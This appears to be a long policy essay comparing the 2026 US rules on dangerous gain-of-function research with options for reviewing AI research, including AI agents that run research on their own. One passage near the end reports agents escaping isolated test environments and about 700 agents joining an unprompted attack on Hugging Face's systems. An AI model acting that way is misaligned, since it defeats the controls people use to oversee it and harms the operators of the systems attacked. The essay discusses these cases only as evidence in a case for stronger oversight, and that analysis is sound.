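Suppose a university laboratory wants to study how a bacterium becomes resistant to a drug. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether the project is or might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and sign a statement of that decision. A university official certifies the application. If the project might qualify, the scientist and a university committee of at least five people with relevant expertise write a first analysis of its risks and benefits.

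If the funding agency is interested, they write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. These go to a single national review body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. The funding agency then decides whether to fund the project. The policy calls the review body "independent third-party", but federal agencies set it up and its members include officials.

The agency has less discretion than this suggests. It cannot fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

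- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first outcome includes creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. The policy separately bans federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions and individuals of concern in other foreign countries.

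These seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. Under that policy they led only to a review, and only for 15 agents, but now they can rule out a project involving any agent. Researchers can no longer get permission for the dangerous version of an experiment by offering a plan to reduce its risk. The purpose of the plan is now to change the experiment until it falls outside the ban.

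The policy also applies after funding is awarded. Scientists must keep reassessing their work, and if it may have crossed the policy's threshold, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. This would catch results that no committee could have predicted from the proposal. University committees must also check approved projects at least once a year.

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose current grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The penalties apply to false statements and to failure to recognise and report dangerous research that nobody had expected. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not of concern.

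The policy is much less strict about publication. Authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks, and journals "should consider" setting up review procedures. But a grant's risk plan can include telling a publisher about the work before submitting the paper, or limiting what information is shared. Terms like these could settle in advance the kind of dispute that the bird flu papers caused.

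The ban does not cover purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves one of the foreign entities of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. Even so, the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* (2026) tells staff that the policy applies to computational work. This may be a cautious reading of an ambiguous policy. Its definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so a team that only writes software might still have to sign the statement. The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that this is not a ban on using AI in hazardous projects.

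### Waiting for the rules

Scientists cannot yet use most of this system, because each agency has to write its own detailed rules first. One passage of the policy gives the agencies 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026, but another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. Universities must also set up their committees by the January date, so they could have to do this on the same day they receive the rules explaining what the committees must do.

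NIH does not appear to have met the earlier date. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of research policy changes, included no NIH rules for the new policy and advised institutions to keep watching for them. It did include NIH's new rules on buying synthetic DNA, issued on 13 November.

The delay matters most to scientists whose work NIH stopped in 2025. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps those projects on hold until the agency has its own requirements. About half of the 40 projects are on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics quoted there object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the halted work is on antibodies and has no direct link to a pathogen.

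### Knowing in advance what is allowed

Federal health officials present the new policy as a simplification. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's office for emergency preparedness, calls it "a single, clear standard". Many scientists find the policy unclear. The Chinese report describes a complaint that the wording on risks and benefits is too broad for researchers to tell beforehand whether an experiment would break the rules.

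The laboratory studying drug resistance, for example, does work that plainly relates to the third outcome. The judgment therefore depends on whether there is a "substantial risk" of producing a resistant strain and whether that strain could do serious harm to society. The policy does not define "substantial risk". A footnote adds that people should weigh the possible benefits for new treatments against the harm, but it does not explain how, so two careful scientists could reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal.

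Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the error bars" on the 2026 policy run from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the 2026 policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

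The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer welcomed the effort to hold other countries to American standards, but wanted funding for safer facilities and training in the United States instead of prohibitions.

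Unclear rules do more damage when the penalties are heavy. Suppose that losing federal money would hurt a laboratory 20 times as much as going through the review. The laboratory should then declare any project with more than a 5% chance of being covered. If most laboratories reason this way, the review body will receive many harmless proposals. Other laboratories may avoid the subject altogether, as Gronvall fears.

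Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus, but people who would have had to apply it found it unclear. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers for two days to discuss it. One participant said that they "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants supported the policy's goals but expected different institutions to interpret the same words differently, so they asked for sharper definitions and practical examples.

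The workshop's participants mostly wanted early guidance, though they were there by invitation and may not represent everyone in their profession. The government has twice moved its checks from publication to funding without giving researchers much help in working out what would be approved. Hattab's guide for people who use AI on biological sequences offers some of that help, but funders don't have to accept the conclusions a researcher draws from it.

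### What screening finds at the end

No matter how strict controls at the funding stage become, some risky results will reach journals and preprint servers, because the work had no federal grant or because nobody predicted the result. Publishers do not appear to report regularly how many manuscripts they flag or refuse on security grounds. Even if they did, a low number could mean either that dangerous manuscripts are rare or that editors fail to recognise them.

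One recent review before publication shows how much can depend on the choice of reviewers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, helped test whether AI-designed proteins could get past the software that screens DNA orders. In the National Academies' workshop record, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), he says reviewers of the team's draft disagreed widely about what was safe to publish. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because the team could end up removing material until every reviewer was satisfied.

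This effect grows with the number of reviewers. If each of five independent reviewers has a 20% chance of objecting to a particular detail, the chance that at least one will object is 67%. Such a panel would remove a lot of material that four out of five experts thought harmless. But reviewers for EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins, agreed fairly readily, perhaps because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks.

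Preprint servers handle far more papers than a panel could read. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested whether software could do the first sorting. Using only titles and abstracts, they searched 52,713 preprints posted on the biology server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms. The search matched 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

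They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria drawn up with American and international control lists in mind. They ran the scoring three times, changing the order of the criteria, and flagged the 232 preprints that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

If the same share held for all 2,361 preprints, about 550 would have a flag. That is roughly 1% of the whole collection, or five a week over the two years. A server could have a specialist check five abstracts a week before posting them, so the approach looks practical even if most flags are false alarms.

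The number of false alarms is unknown because human experts did not check the flags on a large scale. A flag means that an abstract discusses sensitive matters, often for good public health reasons, not that a reader could do anything dangerous with it. The details that would help an attacker are more likely to be in the methods section or supplementary files, which the model was not given. The keyword search would also miss a worrying paper that used unfamiliar terms.

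The scores are not very reliable. Preprints on unrelated subjects scored close to zero, so the model could at least recognise the general topic. But a second model gave the same 1,000 preprints an average of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so a cut-off of 3 would mean something quite different with that model. GPT-4.1's own repeated scores agreed well enough to support tentative conclusions on only 8 of the 17 criteria. The paper also describes some criteria inconsistently, which makes its figures for particular hazards hard to use.

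Sharma and colleagues suggest that authors declare sensitive content when they post a preprint, and that journals keep abstracts open while giving detailed methods only to identified researchers. They also want applicants for grants for risky research to assess their own projects, so the risks would be considered earlier, at the funding stage.

### How far the experience applies to AI

Making a dangerous virus takes a laboratory, materials and trained people. Inspectors can visit the laboratory, and funders can require a safer one. The team with the face model needs only some portraits and a rented computer. Training the largest AI models takes a data centre, which is hard to hide, but most risky AI projects are much smaller.

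The need for a laboratory also protects the public after publication. Someone who reads a paper about a virus still has to do difficult practical work, while someone who downloads the face model's weights can start sorting job applicants right away. Limiting access to finished artefacts could therefore achieve more in AI than editing papers did for bird flu. But biologists have a stronger reason to intervene before the experiment, because the organism could escape during the study.

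Biology also has a checkpoint between designing something and making it. Many laboratories buy their DNA from companies, and an industry consortium with more than 40 members has worked on common ways to screen customers and orders. From July 2027, rules that NIH issued in November will require its grant holders to buy from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. A programmer can turn a published AI method into a working tool without ordering anything from a supplier that might screen the order.

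American biology depends heavily on public money. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the agency as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so its funding conditions apply to much of the field. But the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping privately funded work would take new laws. The gap would be much wider in AI, where private companies build the most capable models. A rule for grant applicants could cover the face team at its university but not a company with the same idea.

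Private funders can set conditions too. At the National Academies workshop, Jaime Yassif of NTI described the Bio Funders Compact, which began in 2024 and encourages governments, foundations and venture capitalists to review biological risks before funding research. Investors in AI could make similar promises, though those who questioned companies closely about risks might lose deals to less demanding investors.

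Biologists could also start from agreed lists. In 2012, an official could check a proposal against 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment, and two officials would usually have reached the same answer. But a new danger would not be on the list. The 2026 policy drops the list of agents for that reason. It covers more, but scientists now complain about the resulting uncertainty. AI has never had a comparable list that most of the field accepts. Even a short one would let people argue about particular entries instead of about what "reasonable" means.

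A 90-day review takes up about 8% of a three-year biology grant, but it would last half as long as a six-month AI project. The White House office responsible for the 2026 policy has to revisit it at least every four years. An AI rule that named particular methods or model sizes would be badly out of date after four years.

Biology and AI differ most in how easily their products can be copied. A laboratory that wants someone else's virus needs a sample or the skill to make one, and both leave traces. Anyone can copy code or model weights in minutes, as happened when Stability AI's image generator leaked. But biological designs are increasingly stored as files too, which is making biology more like AI in this respect.

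### AI tools for biology

AI models that design or analyse proteins and genomes fall between the two fields, and the checks cover them poorly. The 2026 ban does not apply to most purely computational work. Journals cannot make up for this, because many developers never submit a paper. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the National Academies workshop that a lot of people building these tools "don't care about publications" and just post the model on a website.

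Gitter argued that science should be open by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. He thought controlled access could do only so much, and that developers could reduce risks earlier in their research. In some cases the possible harm might be so great that they should not do the work at all, and they would have to consider this long before release. This was one expert's judgement and not a finding, but it follows from how these tools spread. If a developer can publish a model without asking anyone, advice is most likely to reach them in time if it comes before they build the model.

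Leaving viral data out before training, as the developers of several biological models have done, also has a drawback. EvolutionaryScale removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for its protein model ESM-3. The company's Nick Sofroniew told the workshop that this makes the model less valuable to people who study viruses or develop vaccines, and the company is still considering whether to include such sequences in future models.

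## Which work escapes each stage, and what does review cost the rest?

Developers who post a biology model on a website without submitting a paper escape journal review. They may also escape every other check, depending on who funds them and where they work. How much AI research escapes journal review depends heavily on whether one counts papers or models.

### Who gets past each check

Funders can review only the work they pay for, but that includes most published AI research. Industry funded 9% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2022, down from 11% in 2020, and the main funders were public and non-profit bodies, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which classifies publications by author rather than funder, attributes 68% of AI publications in 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry.

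Although academia produces most papers, companies produce most notable models. Of the 95 that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and academia produced one. A condition on research grants would therefore cover most papers but almost none of the work on the most capable systems.

Many company papers have an author whom someone outside the company could question. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 28% of papers on language technology had at least one industry author, but fewer than 3% had only industry authors. About nine in ten of the company papers therefore had a co-author elsewhere, usually at a university. That university's ethics committee would still not have reviewed the project unless it studied people.

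Company papers are also becoming a smaller share of papers at five AI conferences, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). Google DeepMind has reportedly delayed "strategic" papers, and if other companies are doing the same, the research continues where conference reviewers can't see it. The smaller share would be good for coverage if companies were instead doing less research.

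Internal review misses people who have no institution. On Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share AI models, uploads more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, to over a million a year. Most are probably harmless variations on existing models. But Stanford HAI reports that users with no stated affiliation have gained share from American developers among the most downloaded models, so their work is no longer fringe.

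A conference can impose conditions only on papers that authors submit and don't withdraw. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions this year, and authors withdrew about a quarter of them before a decision, for many reasons. Other work never reaches a conference or journal. Of roughly 258,000 AI publications in 2024, databases listed about 62,500 only in preprint repositories, though some of those will appear elsewhere later. For 2008 to 2017, *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) estimated that nearly a quarter of computer science preprints were never formally published.

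Even a paper that goes through review may already be public. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 academics in AI and neighbouring fields, nine of whom called preprints a community norm. Several who used to wait for acceptance before posting now post earlier. One pointed out that the ACL language-technology conferences had dropped a rule against posting shortly before submission.

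In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) matched about half of ICLR's submissions from 2017 to 2025 to a preprint. Authors posted some of these preprints after the decision, so fewer were public before review, and nobody seems to publish a current figure. ICLR accepted papers with a preprint more often than those without. This may be because strong teams post more of their work, but anyone who notices the pattern has another reason to post.

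Publication control lets the most work escape, because it depends on the cooperation of whoever holds the result. The team with the face model could put its weights online at any time without approval from an editor, funder or committee.

### When AI agents do the research

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress. They supplied no scientific ideas, and the agents chose the problems. Within weeks, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month, the agents had produced material for 45 papers in optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts.

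Starting from an empty folder, a run could produce a full set of notes in about a day and a draft paper a few hours later. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing everything would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked.

No person had written a plan for any of the 45 papers, so a funder or ethics committee would have had nothing to read beforehand. The first set of notes took about a day to produce, while a review like the one in the American biology policy would have taken 90 days. Giving advice partway through would also be difficult, because on the first day of one run the agents wrote more notes than the researchers could read in a week.

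A large volume of papers is a problem for review even when the papers are poor, because somebody has to read them to find that out. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours and another that produced papers for about $15 each. Five copies of the first system, running all year, would write as many papers as ICLR received in 2026. Kong and colleagues found that fully automated systems did not yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences.

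Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that when agents both do and review the research, nobody asks whether a result should exist unless someone adds that step. Checking whether a result is correct and new does not help, since some results are dangerous because they are correct. They would let agents run freely in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where they expect correct results to do little harm. That exemption now looks too broad, because the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December were mathematical and affect cryptography that people rely on.

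### Rules for the system instead of advice on each project

Suppose a university tells a research system to study first impressions. Overnight the system could decide to copy portraits, train the face model and draft the paper. Nobody could have advised it on that project, but the university could have set some rules before the first run:

- The system may not download photographs of people until a person has recorded how they gave consent.
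- It must stop and ask before it trains a model to infer a private trait.
- It must report any unexpected ability, such as guessing who is ill.
- It has no means of posting papers, code or weights by itself.

Here early guidance becomes standing rules. An afternoon spent on them covers every project the system will ever choose, and takes far less time than 45 separate conversations. But a mistake in the rules also affects every project. The wording matters more than it does with people, because a researcher can ask what "avoid harmful research" means, while a system may choose an interpretation and proceed without asking.

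Several proposals from 2026 would make some of these rules conditions that must be met before work can proceed. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a person should explicitly authorise any physical experiment that an AI system starts, any irreversible intervention and any release of an agent that can modify itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* would require a documented safety case, limited permissions, complete records and the power to suspend the system at once, but much less for a system that only summarises papers. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) prioritises screening at the point where software starts to control laboratory equipment, because a design can become a physical hazard there.

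Written instructions are a weak way to enforce any of this. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal security tests had escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet. Independent investigators counted about 700 agents that had taken part, without human direction, in an attack on Hugging Face's live systems. A system that lacks the password to a photo archive is safer than one that has the password but is told not to open the archive. Gusev and Bernal Neira admit that their own agents had full access to the machine they ran on, and advise others to be more careful.

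Someone also has to test whether the rules work. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) recommends planting hidden failures in a research system to see whether its checks catch them, much like adding mock applications to an ethics committee's workload. The paper would also require human authors to understand, defend and be able to rewrite whatever they submit. Some users of these systems would see this as a drawback, because it would slow production to the speed at which people can read.

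Committees may also need automation. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that review boards will receive many more proposals written by AI, and suggests automated checks for low-risk studies that follow a template. Under its proposal, if a model predicted that a substance was too toxic, the system would halt the request and send it to human overseers. This could save people a lot of time, though a checking model may miss the same problems as the model whose work it checks.

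None of this applies to someone working at home, who can buy an $800 subscription without a grant and has no ethics committee. The developer of the AI model may be the only outsider who sees such a project, and it can refuse requests and watch for misuse. Developers therefore have a power over hobby research that no funder or university has had. Anthropic's new limits on cryptography research show how this power can harm legitimate users. Developers have no such power over open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers after removing the safeguards.

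### What the checks cost

Partnership on AI ended its 2021 white paper by listing ways its recommendations could go wrong. It argued that these risks were real but did not measure them. The evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere, and for some of the risks there is very little.

The first drawback of review is that it takes time authors and reviewers could have spent on something else. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews this year. If an ethics question added ten minutes to each review, the total would be about 12,700 hours, or roughly seven people working full time for a year. Partnership on AI argues that the effort should match the contribution. Researchers reporting a small advance could cite someone else's discussion of the risks, and a database of willing experts could spread the work. Citing an existing discussion would save more time than the database, which wouldn't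 increase the hours experts have available.

Researchers worry about delay because a rival may publish first while their paper is under review. Partnership on AI lists this fear among the reasons people avoid mentioning risks, and warns that a process slower than AI research will cause resentment. It mainly recommends designing the process well. Researchers interviewed by Zhou and colleagues gave fear of being beaten to publication as a reason for posting preprints, so if a conference adds a slow ethics review, more of its papers may be public before the review starts.

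Review can also discourage good research. Partnership on AI fears that researchers will feel pressure to choose only subjects with obvious benefits, although much useful technology came from basic research that had none. It therefore says restrictions such as redaction and staged release should be rare. The clearest evidence of harm comes from biology, where some tuberculosis projects that NIH stopped in 2025 are still waiting for the agency's rules. Defensive work is vulnerable too, because it usually has to describe an attack. When researchers wrote about AI-designed proteins that could evade DNA screening, the most cautious reviewers had the most influence over what the researchers removed. Nobody can count the studies that were never proposed, so the total harm is unknown.

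Review probably burdens some researchers more than others, although there is little direct evidence. A form that takes 20 hours uses about 1% of a lone student's working year, while a large laboratory can give it to an administrator. Partnership on AI adds that people who write English as a second language may struggle to express a subtle ethical point. It suggests that workshops accept other formats, including stories and artistic works. These might enrich a workshop, but they wouldn't help an author whose ethics section a main conference has criticised as clumsy.

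Empty compliance is better documented. Security researchers have admitted to copying their ethics sections or having a language model write them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It wanted researchers to publish their expected results, including social effects, before starting work. A dated prediction is harder to fake afterwards, but researchers could still submit a generic one. To counter empty compliance, Partnership on AI recommends giving authors examples, explaining decisions openly and getting senior people to take the process seriously.

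A completed review can make people feel safer than they are. Some of the computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed, for example, relied on their IRB to catch effects on society. Partnership on AI thinks this false sense of safety is most likely when review happens only once, and recommends that researchers keep reconsidering the risks as the work develops.

Finally, review can lead people to hide risks. If a conference rejects papers because of the dangers their authors describe, authors will describe fewer. Partnership on AI's rule is that a larger contribution deserves more discussion of consequences, but it saw that an author could avoid the work by making the contribution sound small. It proposes rewarding thorough authors and having separate experts judge the danger without relying only on the authors' list. It is nearly impossible to measure how often people hide risks.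 Stanford's panel often found risks that applicants had left out, but most of those applicants may honestly have missed them.

These costs depend on timing:

| Cost | Falls mainly on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing work that comes to nothing | Early review | Many plans fail or change for unrelated reasons |
| Lost discoveries | Early review, if it can stop a project | Nobody learns what the project would have found |
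| False reassurance | Early review | Approval comes before the surprises |
| Wasted research effort | Late review | The team has already spent the money and time |
| Losing a race to publish | Late review | A rival can overtake a finished paper while it waits |
| Empty compliance | Late review | The text is the easiest thing left to change |
| Hiding risks | Late review, and early gates | An honest answer could cost the team its paper or grant |
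| Unequal burdens | Both | Small teams have nobody to share the paperwork |

Early advice avoids two of the worst harms of review, because an adviser who cannot stop a project cannot block a discovery and gives the team less reason to hide anything. But it still takes time on plans that go nowhere, and it can falsely reassure people, perhaps more than a review that can block work, since a friendly conversation leaves no record of what the team didn't tell the adviser.

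### The case for openness

A defender of openness can argue that review covers research unevenly. It most easily reaches academics who apply for grants, answer to committees and publish their findings. It has much less hold on companies, which built nearly all of the 95 notable models of 2025. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code. Extra checks would therefore slow the researchers whose work outsiders can inspect, including those who test the companies' claims, and leave the most secretive developers further ahead.

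Openness also helps people find faults. Open attempts to break cryptography helped make it trustworthy, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that AI needs the same scrutiny. Someone can corrupt a model by planting bad examples in its training data, or extract private data from a finished model. Users can't check for such weaknesses in a component they don't know they have. The institute cites JBoss, software that companies quietly shipped inside dozens of products, often in versions with security holes that nobody could repair.

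The benefits of research are at least as hard to predict as the harms. A committee can more easily imagine an employer misusing the face model than a doctor using the same method to detect a disease ten years later. Reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious, because they may face a scandal if they approve a harmful project, but nobody will complain if they block one that would have led to a treatment. Partnership on AI itself says that for most research the responsible course is to publish as widely as possible.

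This is a strong case against making every project wait for permission and against withholding papers without a specific reason. It is much weaker against advice, since a team that has discussed its photographs with a colleague can still publish everything. It also depends on scrutiny leading to repairs, but measuring the face model's errors would not stop employers from using it. Openness at the end also does not excuse harm during the research, such as the harm to users of r/ChangeMyView.

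### If all research is dual-use

Another objection is that reviewers focus on the wrong research. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans argues that any research can have harmful uses, so it is misleading to separate a small dangerous group from a safe remainder. American biosecurity policy concentrated on listed pathogens and directly harmful knowledge, so officials put most of their effort into research they already knew might be worrying. New dangers are then most likely to come from the fields that get the least attention.

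The chemists who discovered that their drug-finding software could design nerve agents fit this argument well. They had good intentions and had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, but they had not thought about misuse of their software until a security conference invited them to speak about it. The software project involved no listed pathogen, so a committee checking it against a list of pathogens would probably have approved it.

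Evans wants researchers, funders and officials to pay attention to security throughout a project, and to change what the whole system teaches and rewards. Grant panels could include social scientists and security specialists, and funders could involve them even earlier. At DARPA, the US military's research agency, advisers on ethics and dual use have influenced how programme managers write their calls for proposals. Nobody has applied at that stage, so researchers lose no work if the call changes.

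Knowing that "all research is dual-use" doesn't help reviewers decide where to look first. Reviewing each of the 258,000 AI publications from 2024 for one hour would take about 143 people a full year, and most of that time would go to harmless work. Evans accepts that lists remain essential, even though their use is very limited. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often serious dangers belong to a familiar type. Inferring private traits from faces is familiar enough to put on a list, but the chemists' software was not familiar enough before 2022.

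Evans's argument supports broad training better than broad review. Every year about 6,000 students enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology, where they learn to consider a project's social effects while designing it. There is no comparable figure for whether their later work is safer. But people keep their training when they move to a company or start working alone, and a funder or ethics committee may never see the work they do there.
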